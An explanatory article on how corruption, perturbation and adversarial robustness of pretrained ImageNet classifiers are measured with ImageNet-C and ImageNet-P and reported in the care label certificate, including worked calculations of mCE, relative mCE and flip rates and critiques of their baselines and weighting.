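# Corruption, perturbation and noise robustness of ImageNet classifiers in deployment certification

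## ImageNet classifiers and what a deployment certificate says about them

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each labeled with the object it shows. Researchers use it to train and compare image classifiers, which are programs that assign pictures to categories. The version discussed here has 1,000 categories and 50,000 validation images, which developers keep out of training and use for testing.

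Few people who deploy an ImageNet classifier train it themselves. They download a pretrained model, whose weights are already fixed, and use it unchanged. They usually choose one by its top-1 accuracy, the share of validation images for which the model's first guess is the correct label. On unaltered images this is called clean accuracy, and one minus clean accuracy is the clean error. Clean accuracy is a fair guide to how a model will do on more photographs of the same kind. But a camera on a vehicle or above a conveyor belt also produces blurred images, foggy images, and frames that differ from the previous one by a one-pixel shift. Some proposed certificates for pretrained models therefore list robustness scores beside the accuracy.

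A classifier arrives at its guess by computing a score for every one of the 1,000 classes and returning the class with the highest. The gap between that score and the runner-up's is the margin. Writing $z_{(1)}(x)$ and $z_{(2)}(x)$ for the highest and second-highest scores on an image $x$,

$$m(x) = z_{(1)}(x) - z_{(2)}(x).$$

Suppose a classifier scores a photograph of a cat 9.1 for "tabby" and 8.9 for "tiger cat". The margin is 0.2, and any change to the picture that raises the second score by more than 0.2 relative to the first will flip the prediction. Top-1 accuracy counts a correct prediction the same whether its margin is small or large. However, margins are hard to compare between models, because doubling every score a network produces doubles its margins without changing any prediction.

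### Three definitions of robustness

By the late 2010s, much of the research literature used "robustness" to mean only resistance to deliberate attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, distinguished three properties. In their notation, $f$ is the classifier and $(x, y)$ is an image with its correct label, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$.

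Corruption robustness is the chance that the classifier is still correct after a visible degradation such as blur, snow or heavy compression, averaged over a set $C$ of such degradations:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x)) = y)\big].$$

Perturbation robustness concerns changes so slight that the answer ought not to move at all, such as a small rotation or a little more brightness. It is the chance that the prediction stays the same, averaged over a set $\mathcal{E}$ of small changes:

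$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{E}}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x))\big].$$

Adversarial robustness replaces the average with the worst case. Someone who knows the model looks for the most damaging change $\delta$ within a small budget $b$, and the measure is how often the classifier remains correct:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\ \mathbb{P}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big].$$

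The probability is again over labelled images drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, and $\|\delta\|_p$ is the size of the change. With $p = \infty$, a common choice, it is the largest change to any single input value. As written, the formula uses one $\delta$ for all images. The usual attacks compute a new $\delta$ for each image, which is a harder test, and the formula for that test has the minimum inside the probability.

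The condition for perturbation robustness does not depend on the correct label $y$. A classifier that labeled every image "toucan" would therefore have perfect perturbation robustness, but its corruption robustness would be about one in a thousand if the classes were equally common. A model can also have high average-case robustness but low worst-case robustness. It may withstand random noise on nearly every photograph and still fail on most of them when an attacker chooses the noise, because random changes seldom point in the direction that reduces the margin fastest.

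The two averages also depend on how often each kind of change occurs in the world, which Hendrycks and Dietterich intend $C$ and $\mathcal{E}$ to reflect. Nobody knows these frequencies exactly, and they differ between a hospital scanner and a car in Norway. As a substitute, Hendrycks and Dietterich built two fixed test sets from the validation images: ImageNet-C, with 15 corruptions at five severities each, and ImageNet-P, with sequences of slightly altered copies under 10 kinds of perturbation. Scores on both depend only on which classes a model ranks highest. They did not use predicted probabilities directly to score stability because models differ in calibration, the degree to which a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

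### The care label

The care label is the clearest example of a certificate that uses these tests. *The Care Label Concept* (Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues, 2021), from TU Dortmund University and the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, proposed it for people who want to deploy a learned model much as they would use a kitchen appliance. Model cards and fact sheets already described a pretrained model's training, data and performance in text for developers. The care label is for users with neither the time nor the inclination to study the method. It fits on a page and grades each property from A (best) to D (worst), like an energy label or the Nutri-Score on food. It also has small badges, like the washing symbols in a shirt. For instance, a picture of a mobile phone marks a model that suits devices with little memory.

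The label has two halves. The upper, static half lists properties that do not depend on the user's machine: accuracy, the number of arithmetic operations per prediction, the number of parameters, and the energy consumed in training. Most of these values come from the literature or are computed from the architecture. Training energy is estimated by measuring power draw and time over ten passes through the training data, then scaling to the number of passes in the published training recipe.

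Morik and colleagues compared four pretrained PyTorch models for the first ImageNet labels. AlexNet is the oldest, VGG11 and ResNet-18 are later and deeper, and MobileNetV3-Large is a compact network for phones.

| Model | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Top-5 accuracy (%) | Parameters (millions) | Operations per prediction (billions) | Training energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.52 | 79.07 | 61.10 | 1.43 | 2.47 |
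| VGG11 | 69.02 | 88.63 | 132.86 | 15.23 | 18.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.76 | 89.08 | 11.69 | 3.64 | 6.55 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 74.04 | 91.34 | 5.48 | 0.45 | 35.13 |

Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the true label is among the five highest-scoring classes. By top-1 accuracy, MobileNetV3-Large classifies 8,760 more of the 50,000 images correctly than AlexNet. MobileNetV3-Large is the newest and smallest model and needs the fewest operations, but its training took 600 passes through the data, compared with 90 for ResNet-18, and more than five times the energy. Hendrycks and Dietterich had earlier reported clean errors of 43.5% for AlexNet, 31.0% for VGG-11 and 30.2% for ResNet-18. These match the care label's accuracies to within rounding, so readers can compare the two papers' robustness results for these three models with some confidence. The 2019 results do not include MobileNetV3-Large.

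The lower, dynamic half of the label lists runtime, memory and energy per prediction, which the researchers measured by running the model. These figures change with the hardware, so the label also names the machine. The researchers took the measurements on 3,000 images using one workstation, with and without its graphics processor. ResNet-18 took 31.41 milliseconds per image on the main processor alone and 1.62 with the graphics processor. The operation counts in the static half were a poor guide to runtime. MobileNetV3-Large needs about an eighth of ResNet-18's operations but was barely faster on either setup, which the researchers attribute to running the plain PyTorch version without tuning it for the platform.

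The dynamic half also includes three robustness scores, headed Corr, Pert and Noise. "Corr" stands for corruption, not correlation, and measures how much a model's error rises on ImageNet-C. "Pert" stands for perturbation and measures how often predictions flip on ImageNet-P.

"Noise" may be the most misleading of the three names, since the column reports the result of an adversarial attack rather than the effect of random noise. The attack, projected gradient descent, uses the model's own gradients to search for a damaging change. Ordinary random noise, such as the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, is one of the corruptions and counts under Corr. The three columns thus roughly match the three definitions of 2019, although each score is a particular statistic with its own conventions.

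### Two senses of "certified"

Morik and colleagues call their software a certification suite, and "certified" has two easily confused meanings in this field. A certificate can be a test report that gives a model a letter grade based on its measured results on known images. Research on robust classifiers mostly uses the word for something stronger, a proof or a statistical bound that a prediction, or a failure rate, holds over a stated set of changes.

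Tests and proofs support different conclusions about images that nobody has tested. A model's error on 50,000 artificially fogged photographs describes only those photographs, and a buyer has to infer from it how the model will perform in next winter's fog. A proof that one prediction survives every change of at most one brightness level per pixel covers more variants than anyone could test, but it doesn't cover larger changes, and real fog changes an image far more than that.

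The care label suite also grades Markov random fields, probabilistic models with a well-developed theory, and bases their reliability grades on what theory guarantees about the algorithm used. The junction tree algorithm, which computes probabilities exactly, gets an A. Loopy belief propagation, an approximation that takes less computation but has no such guarantee, gets a D. The suite then tests whether a given program matches the theory by comparing its probabilities with exact ones and checking whether its running time grows with problem size as predicted.

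Methods for proving properties of neural networks existed in 2021, including solvers that verify networks built from rectified linear units, a common type of unit. Morik and colleagues did not use these methods to grade deep networks because the general bounds were the same for different types of network, so they could not distinguish better types from worse ones, and because the amount of computation required was prohibitive. They therefore issued labels only for a particular trained model on a particular data set, and filled the robustness fields with test results, graded relative to the other models in the comparison.

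An ImageNet care label is therefore a certificate in the weaker sense. The care label paper concludes from ResNet-18's robustness grades of C and D that nobody should use the model in safety-critical areas, and it extends the warning to deep networks in general. That advice may well be sound, but a grade that ranks a model among four cannot by itself show that any of them is safe or unsafe.

### The label since 2021

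The care label did not become a standard, and its successors soon focused on energy. *Advancing the Sustainability of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Fischer, 2025), a doctoral dissertation by one of the label's original authors, describes this shift. An energy label for machine-learning models followed in 2022. It dropped the theoretical properties, used five grades instead of four and combined the measurements into one overall grade, with weights that users can set. The example in the dissertation shows power draw, runtime, accuracy and model size, but no robustness score. A companion online tool, described in *How can we analyze the energy efficiency of Machine Learning models?* (Fischer, 2023), let users compare the efficiency of well-known ImageNet models across several platforms. Two projects by other groups, GAISSALabel and the AI Energy Score, also focused on energy.

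*Towards More Sustainable and Trustworthy Reporting in Machine Learning* (2024), by Fischer, Thomas Liebig and Morik, introduced STREP, software that rescales each measurement against the best model on the same hardware and generates labels from the result. The newest labels include robustness again, but as a single figure headed "Corrupted Robustness" where the care label had three. One label gives MobileNetV3-Small 63.2% accuracy, 59.3% corrupted robustness and an overall A. Another gives the larger EfficientNetB4 81.3% accuracy, 68.4% corrupted robustness and an overall C. EfficientNetB4 is more accurate and more robust, but it uses nearly three times the energy and takes almost twice as long. The overall letter combines all four properties, so someone who looked only at the letter would pick the less robust model.

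*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) is the only study so far of how practitioners react to this label format. It used these two labels in interviews with 16 people, including software developers, a maintenance manager, a startup founder and a student. Three rated themselves as experts in AI, eight as engineers, four as users and one as a beginner. The interviewers showed each person the first label, then the second, then other kinds of documentation for comparison, and finally asked whom they would trust to issue such labels.

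Most interviewees liked the format. They made more than 50 remarks about its value for making decisions, and several praised it as a way to explain models to customers. They disagreed about who should do the certifying. Many wanted a central, independent body but could not say which, and nearly half worried that an authority might be biased or open to bribery. Others preferred to let anyone run the labelling software and check the result.

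The interviewees understood robustness least. The researchers coded 18 passages of confusion about it and 15 about accuracy; the later conference version of *Bridging the Communication Gap*, by Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, reports the finding without the counts. One interviewee, a solution engineer, took the robustness figure to mean "that the model hallucinates very little", a failing of chatbots that an image classifier cannot have. Robustness had also mattered little to the interviewees earlier, when the conversation was still about AI in general. At that stage, 15 remarks concerned predictive quality and four concerned consistency or robustness.

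Sixteen volunteers are a small sample, and the recruitment probably favoured people who already liked the idea. The researchers had also made the labels they were asking about, and five participants were their former colleagues. These factors would tend to inflate the praise but would not obviously cause confusion, so the misreadings are more believable than the praise. The misreadings are also partly understandable, because "Corrupted Robustness" suggests blur and fog, while Fischer and colleagues explain the figure as robustness to adversarial perturbations.

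## The corruption score

The Corr column of the care label gives each model's relative mean corruption error, or relative mCE, on ImageNet-C. It measures how much the model's error rises on degraded photographs, relative to the rise in AlexNet's error on the same photographs. A value of 1 means the two errors rise about equally on average, and lower is better.

### How ImageNet-C is built

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote a program for each of 15 corruptions and ran it on the ImageNet validation images. The 15 corruptions fall into four families, and most imitate something that happens to real cameras or image files.

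| Family | Corruption | What it imitates | AlexNet's error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Low light | 88.6 |
| Noise | Shot noise | Random variation in the light that arrives | 89.4 |
| Noise | Impulse noise | Bit errors | 92.3 |
| Blur | Defocus blur | An image out of focus | 82.0 |
| Blur | Frosted glass blur | A frosted window or panel | 82.6 |
| Blur | Motion blur | A camera moving quickly | 78.6 |
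| Blur | Zoom blur | A camera rushing toward the object | 79.8 |
| Weather | Snow | Falling snow | 86.7 |
| Weather | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window | 82.7 |
| Weather | Fog | Fog | 81.9 |
| Weather | Brightness | Changing daylight | 56.5 |
| Digital | Contrast | Unusual lighting | 85.3 |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | Small regions stretched or squeezed | 64.6 |
| Digital | Pixelation | An enlarged low-resolution image | 71.8 |
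| Digital | JPEG compression | Heavy file compression | 60.7 |

The last column is AlexNet's top-1 error on each corruption, averaged over severities. On unaltered images its error is 43.5%.

Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 test conditions. Applied to the 50,000 validation images, these produce 3.75 million pictures. The mildest severity barely changes a photograph, while the strongest can nearly destroy it. Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruption within a severity where they could. For example, every picture gets its own fog cloud.

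Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a little JPEG damage. In the notes to their code, they strongly recommend testing on these stored files rather than generating the corruptions again, so that everyone tests on the same images.

The test is meant to measure how well a classifier handles degradations that were absent from its training. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the 15 test corruptions and ask anyone who does so to state it clearly. They allow training on ImageNet and any other data, as well as cropping, mirroring and other distortions, such as uniform noise. For tuning, they supply four extra corruptions, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changed color saturation.

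### From error rates to a score

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the top-1 error of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error adds up the errors at the five severities and divides by AlexNet's total:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error is the plain average over the 15 corruptions:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}^f_c.$$

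The division puts easy and hard corruptions on a common scale, since fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Researchers usually give the result as a percentage, with AlexNet at 100, so it can be mistaken for the share of images misclassified. ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, has an mCE of 76.7%. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) measured its accuracy on ImageNet-C at 39.2%, which is an error rate of 60.8%.

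Relative mCE uses only the rise above the clean error:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

The final score is again the mean over the 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich printed the formula without brackets, so a reader could take it to subtract the clean error once from the sum of five errors. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) adds the brackets, so the clean error is subtracted at every severity. The ratio is then the model's average rise in error divided by AlexNet's average rise.

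Take ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise. Its published corruption error is 80%, and AlexNet's mean error under this noise is 88.6%, so ResNet-50's own mean error is about

$$0.80 \times 88.6\% \approx 70.9\%.$$

ResNet-50's clean error is 23.9%, so noise adds 47.0 percentage points. AlexNet goes from 43.5% to 88.6%, a rise of 45.1 points. The relative corruption error is

$$\frac{70.9 - 23.9}{88.6 - 43.5} = \frac{47.0}{45.1} \approx 1.04,$$

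which matches the published figure of 104%. Subtracting the clean error only once would have given 0.83, so the published results confirm the brackets.

ResNet-50 therefore does better than AlexNet on corruption error but worse on the relative measure. It is still the better choice for noisy pictures, because it classifies 29.1% of them correctly, compared with AlexNet's 11.4%. It also keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy, about 38% against 20%. It does worse on the relative measure only because that measure counts lost percentage points, and ResNet-50 starts from a higher clean accuracy.

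The extreme case is a classifier that labels every image "toucan". Its error is about 99.9% with or without corruption, so its relative mCE is zero, while its mCE is about 129%. Relative mCE is still useful for finding out whether a model degrades gracefully, but it makes sense only alongside clean accuracy, and the care label shows both.

### Two models with almost the same accuracy

The best argument for testing corruption separately is that models with nearly equal accuracy on clean images can differ much more on corrupted ones. In the 2019 results, VGG-11 had a clean error of 31.0% and ResNet-18 had 30.2%, a difference of about 400 images in 50,000. Their mCEs were 93.5% and 84.7%. Converted back into ordinary error rates with AlexNet's figures, these scores correspond to average errors of about 74% for VGG-11 and 67% for ResNet-18, a difference of about seven percentage points.

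The gap between the two models also varies by corruption. On zoom blur, VGG-11 has a corruption error of 91% and ResNet-18 has 89%. On pixelated images, VGG-11's is 107%, worse than AlexNet's, and ResNet-18's is 80%. That difference matters to a buyer whose cameras deliver small, enlarged pictures, but neither accuracy nor the average corruption error shows it.

Clean accuracy has some value for predicting performance on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that, among the networks they tested, models with similar clean errors mostly had fairly similar corruption errors, and that better accuracy accounted for most of the improvement in mCE from AlexNet to ResNet. Relative mCE barely improved over the same period, and for many of the later models it was worse than AlexNet's.

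### The Corr column

Morik and colleagues chose relative mCE for the care label. Their values appear below, beside the 2019 results. The clean error for MobileNetV3-Large comes from the care label's accuracy figure.

| Model | Clean error (%) | mCE, 2019 (%) | Relative mCE, 2019 (%) | Corr, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.00 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 | 1.18 |
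| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 1.02 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 26.0 | not tested | not tested | 0.94 |

AlexNet's value of 1.00 shows that it was the baseline here too. MobileNetV3-Large is the only one of the four models whose error rises less than AlexNet's. ResNet-18 scores slightly worse than AlexNet, although ResNet-18 classifies more images correctly under each of the 15 corruptions. AlexNet would have come last if the label had used ordinary mCE.

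The 2021 values are close to those of 2019 and put the three shared models in the same order. VGG-11 moved by 0.05 and ResNet-18 by 0.02, the same as the gap between ResNet-18 and AlexNet on the label. That gap was 0.04 in the 2019 results, so the order may well be real, but the difference is too small to support a strong conclusion.

The formula printed in the care label paper does not produce these values. It is again a mean over the corruptions, but in the notation used above, with $b$ for the baseline, the term for each corruption is

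$$\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_{s} E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}}{\sum_{s} E^b_{s,c}-E^b_{\text{clean}}}.$$

For AlexNet, $f$ and $b$ are the same model, so the large fraction equals 1 for every corruption. Multiplying by one fifth gives 0.2, but the paper's table has 1.00. The extra factor must be a mistake in the write-up, because both sums already run over the five severities and their ratio needs no further averaging.

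The printed formula also lacks the brackets. If the software had subtracted the clean error only once, ResNet-18 would have scored about 0.86 on the 2019 error rates, rather than the reported 1.02. Morik and colleagues evidently computed the usual measure and misprinted it. Anyone who wrote new software from the paper would get scores that are far too small, and even a fragile model would look excellent when compared with the published label.

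### The AlexNet baseline

Even a correctly computed mCE depends on its baseline, the 2012 network AlexNet, whose error on each corruption determines how much that corruption counts. AlexNet's error is 92.3% under impulse noise and 56.5% under changed brightness, so one extra percentage point of error on brightness adds 1.6 times as much to a model's mCE as one extra point on impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline could be used, including an imaginary one that is always wrong, in which case mCE would be the average error.

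The imbalance is much worse in relative mCE. AlexNet's error rises by 48.8 points under impulse noise but by only 13.0 under changed brightness, so an extra point on brightness counts almost four times as much as one on impulse noise. AlexNet also handles JPEG compression comparatively well, with a rise of 17.2 points.

The AlexNet baseline can inflate a score, as it did for SqueezeNet, a compact network in the 2019 comparison. SqueezeNet's relative mCE was 117.9%, and nearly half of the excess over 100% came from JPEG compression alone, where its relative error was 229%. SqueezeNet does classify compressed images badly, with an error of about 81%, but the penalty is so large largely because AlexNet classifies them well.

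### Equal weights for overlapping corruptions

Of the 15 corruptions, three are kinds of noise and four are kinds of blur. If a model that resists one kind of noise usually resists the others, the average counts much the same ability three times. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, tested this by training three copies of the same network, one on ordinary images only, one with corruption $c_1$ added to half of its training images, and one with corruption $c_2$ added to half. They then checked whether training on one corruption made the network more robust to the other.

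Their robustness score $R^m_c$ is the accuracy of model $m$ on corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy. Writing $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the models trained on $c_1$ and $c_2$, and $0$ for the ordinary one, the overlap is

$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{0}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{0}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{0}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{0}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}.$$

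Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the tested corruption. The overlap is 1 when the two corruptions are the same and 0 when training on one doesn't help with the other. Laugros and colleagues computed it for every pair of corruptions in ImageNet-C, using 100 of the 1,000 classes. The three noises overlapped strongly with each other, as did the wider group of corruptions that damage fine texture, which also includes blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression. Two architectures gave very similar results.

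They then split ImageNet-C into a group of eight corruptions (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and a group of the other seven, and looked at four ResNet-50 models that other researchers had trained for robustness. All four had improved more on the first group. The model trained with DeepAugment improved the most, lowering corruption error by 22 points on the first group and 10 on the second. Developers who work to lower mCE will naturally do best on the first group, because it makes up most of the average.

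The right weights depend on where the model will be used, so it makes sense to publish the 15 errors separately and let buyers apply their own weights. However, the full list would not fit on a one-page label.

An average also doesn't measure robustness to corruptions it leaves out. Laugros and colleagues found two that did not overlap with any of the 15, a uniform frame around the edge of the image and a uniform square placed at random within it. The DeepAugment model did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on both, with corruption errors of 60% against 53% for the frame and 72% against 63% for the square. Similar obstructions, such as a sticker on a lens, can easily occur in deployment. Later data sets fill other gaps. Wang and colleagues describe ImageNet-3DCC, which uses scene geometry to make its corruptions more realistic, and another set that combines corruptions in pairs.

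The severities also have equal weight, including the strongest, at which the object in some pictures may be impossible for anyone to recognize. ImageNet-C counts errors on those pictures in full, though they reveal little about the classifier. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal image representations, leaves out severity 5 because it often hides the object. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), a study of how well vision-language models state their own uncertainty, leaves out motion and zoom blur because they may change the meaning of the picture. It also uses only one kind of noise, since the kinds have very similar effects.

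### Compressed files and resized images

The JPEG files make results repeatable, but they can also lower a classifier's measured accuracy. Ford and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested an Inception v3 classifier that they had trained on images with Gaussian noise. On the most severe Gaussian noise, it was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory, just before classification. It was 10% accurate on the released JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions of a picture.

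Averaged over all five severities, an ordinary Inception v3 lost 3.7 points to the compression, going from 40.3% to 36.6%, while the noise-trained version fell from 67.5% to 40.3%. Training with noise thus appears to add 27 points without compression but less than four with it. The compression undermines comparisons between models because it lowers the scores of noise-trained models far more.

Researchers have not settled on one version of ImageNet-C. Rusak and colleagues used the JPEG files, as ImageNet-C's creators advise. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, applied the corruptions in memory. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, treated the two versions as separate tests, which is the most careful approach. The stored files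 are better for comparing models with published scores, while the in-memory version is better for measuring the effect of noise alone.

Image size causes a similar problem. The standard test uses pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, but some networks expect another size. Shrinking a noisy picture averages neighboring pixels, which removes some of the noise. For example, averaging four independent noise values halves their typical size. For this reason, *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023), which used networks for 64-pixel images, used a smaller corrupted data set made for that size. Hendrycks and Dietterich also provide a version for Inception networks.

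The order of the processing steps can also matter. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, offers code that regenerates ImageNet-C. A later version of that code corrected the file encoding and the order of cropping and resizing, so two testers could have used the same data set name for different pictures. Buyers can also corrupt their own photographs with the Python package *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, from PyPI, but it expects 224-pixel images, so they would have to shrink larger photographs before adding the corruption.

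Published baselines differ too. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that another group's ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of 80.6%, compared with 76.7% for theirs. That difference is about half the gap between ResNet-50 and ResNet-18. A score is hard to interpret unless the label also specifies the exact weights, the version of the files and the preprocessing.

### Training that resembles the test

Developers can easily follow the rule against training on the 15 corruptions but defeat its purpose by training on images that resemble them. They often use data augmentation, adding altered copies of images to the training set. Mintun and colleagues trained models on small images with various augmentations, excluding motion blur, and then tested them on motion blur. Shifting and rotating the images helped considerably, but changing their colors didn't. The training had overlaid several shifted copies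 of the same picture, which looks a lot like blur.

To measure such resemblance, they passed altered and unaltered images through a network and recorded the average change in its last hidden layer. Call that change $\phi(t)$ for an alteration $t$. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average to the nearest of many sampled augmentations $A$:

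$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\|\phi(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[\phi(c)]\big\|.$$

They used the nearest sample because a network can learn to handle an alteration even if it appears in only a small fraction of the training images. Across 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations, a smaller distance was associated with a lower error for most corruptions. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Brightness was an exception.

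Mintun and colleagues then built a new test, ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"), by creating 30 new corruptions and keeping the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error on both tests, 58.1% on the old one and 57.7% on the new one. A model trained with patches of Gaussian noise had an error of 49.3% on the old test but 56.6% on the new one, so it lost almost all of its advantage over the ordinary ResNet-50. A combination of two broader methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, went from 41.0% to 48.3% and kept more than half of its advantage. Five other models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, so it is unlikely that the new test was simply harder.

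Overlap can reverse a ranking. Rusak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise at the strengths used in ImageNet-C and printed its result in brackets as a warning. The model reached 49.2% accuracy on the full test, slightly ahead of an AugMix model at 48.3%. With the three noise corruptions removed, AugMix led 50.4% to 45.2%. But AugMix has some overlap with the test too. Its developers had removed contrast, brightness and several other operations from its training to keep it separate from the test, yet Rusak and colleagues noticed that one remaining operation, which reduces the number of color levels, looks much like JPEG compression.

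Nobody can enforce the rule for models trained on pictures collected from the web. *LAION-C* (2025), which introduces six new distortions for testing such models, notes that web collections already contain blurred and compressed images and that recent models' scores on ImageNet-C are close to their ceiling. A low error may then mean either that the model copes well with unfamiliar damage or that it saw similar damage in training. The difference hardly matters to a buyer who expects only blur and compression, but it matters a great deal to one who wants protection against unforeseen damage.

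## The perturbation score

The Pert column of the care label gives each model's flip probability on ImageNet-P. This is how often the model's top prediction changes between two nearly identical versions of the same photograph. A value of 0.08 means eight changes per hundred comparisons, and lower is better.

### The sequences in ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ten sequences from every validation image, one for each kind of perturbation. This gave 500,000 sequences of more than 30 frames each, or over 15 million frames in total. They used only ten perturbations, fewer than the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, to limit the size of the data set and the time it takes to run.

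Eight of the perturbations are gradual, meaning each frame differs slightly from the one before. In a translation sequence, the picture moves one pixel to the left per frame. In a tilt sequence, it turns a little in three dimensions, as if the camera had moved. The other gradual perturbations are rotation, scale, brightness, snow, motion blur and zoom blur. The changes add up over a sequence, but each is so small that even the last frame is still a good picture.

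For the other two perturbations, Gaussian noise and shot noise, the first frame is the clean photograph, and every later frame is that photograph with its own faint layer of noise. The noise does not increase from frame to frame, so the noisy frames have no natural order. The test therefore compares each of them with the clean first frame rather than with the frame before it.

As with ImageNet-C, developers are not supposed to train on the test perturbations, and they get speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and shear as extra perturbations for tuning. Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge that the cropping they allow in training overlaps with the translation perturbation, so the separation is imperfect.

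The sequences are MP4 video files, according to project notes copied on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. MP4 compression usually discards some fine detail, so the frames probably have compression damage as well as the intended perturbation, much like the JPEG files of ImageNet-C.

### From flips to a score

Suppose there are $m$ sequences for perturbation $p$, each with $n$ frames, and let $\hat y_{i,j}$ be the class that classifier $f$ predicts for frame $j$ of sequence $i$. The flip probability of $f$ is

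$$\mathrm{FP}^f_p = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (i,j) \text{ with } j \ge 2 \text{ and } \hat y_{i,j} \neq \hat y_{i,j-1}}{m(n-1)}.$$

The numerator counts the flips, and the denominator is the number of comparisons. For the noise sequences, $\hat y_{i,1}$ replaces $\hat y_{i,j-1}$.

Here are a model's predictions on two imaginary sequences of five frames:

| Sequence | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 | Changes from previous frame | Differences from first frame |
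|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | tabby | tiger cat | tiger cat | tiger cat | tiger cat | 1 | 4 |
| B | tabby | tiger cat | tabby | tiger cat | tabby | 4 | 2 |

Each sequence has four comparisons. If the perturbation is gradual, the flip probability is

$$\frac{1+4}{2\times 4} = 0.625,$$

and if it is noise, the same predictions give $(4+2)/8 = 0.75$. Under the gradual rule, sequence A costs the model only one flip, because it changed its answer once and then kept to it. If both photographs show a tabby, the model is right on one frame of sequence A and on three frames of sequence B, yet sequence B has four times as many flips.

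Some perturbations cause more flips than others. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's flip probability, which gives the flip rate, and then average over the ten perturbations to get the mean flip rate, or mFR:

$$\mathrm{FR}^f_p = \frac{\mathrm{FP}^f_p}{\mathrm{FP}^{\text{AlexNet}}_p}, \qquad \mathrm{mFR}^f = \frac{1}{10}\sum_p \mathrm{FR}^f_p.$$

For example, ResNet-18 changes its prediction for 15.6% of neighboring frame pairs in the scale sequences. AlexNet does so for 23.53%, so ResNet-18's flip rate, which is its percentage divided by AlexNet's, is 66%.

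Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives more weight to perturbations that rarely cause AlexNet to flip. That probability is 4.89% for brightness and 30.06% for shot noise, so one extra flip per hundred comparisons adds about 20 percentage points to a model's flip rate on brightness but about three on shot noise. A plain average of flip probabilities would weight every flip equally, and the perturbations that cause the most flips would dominate it.

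These figures also depend on the size of the step between frames. For a harder test, researchers can compare each frame with the one two places ahead, or use noise sequences with stronger noise. The data set includes both options, so flip probabilities are comparable only when measured at the same step.

### The top-5 distance

In applications that show users several guesses, the whole list should stay steady. The top-5 distance measures how much the order of a model's five best guesses changes from one frame to the next. It adds up how many places each of the five classes moves, and a class that drops out of the list counts as moving to sixth place, however far it falls.

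Suppose the top-five list for a cat photograph is tabby, tiger cat, Egyptian cat, Persian cat, lynx. If tabby and tiger cat swap places in the next frame, each moves one place, so the distance is 2. If another class replaces lynx, the distance is 1. If the whole list reverses, the distance is 12. The swap at the top also counts as a flip, but the loss of lynx doesn't. As with flips, the usual summary divides the distance for each perturbation by AlexNet's distance. The average of the ten ratios is the mean top-5 distance, or mT5D.

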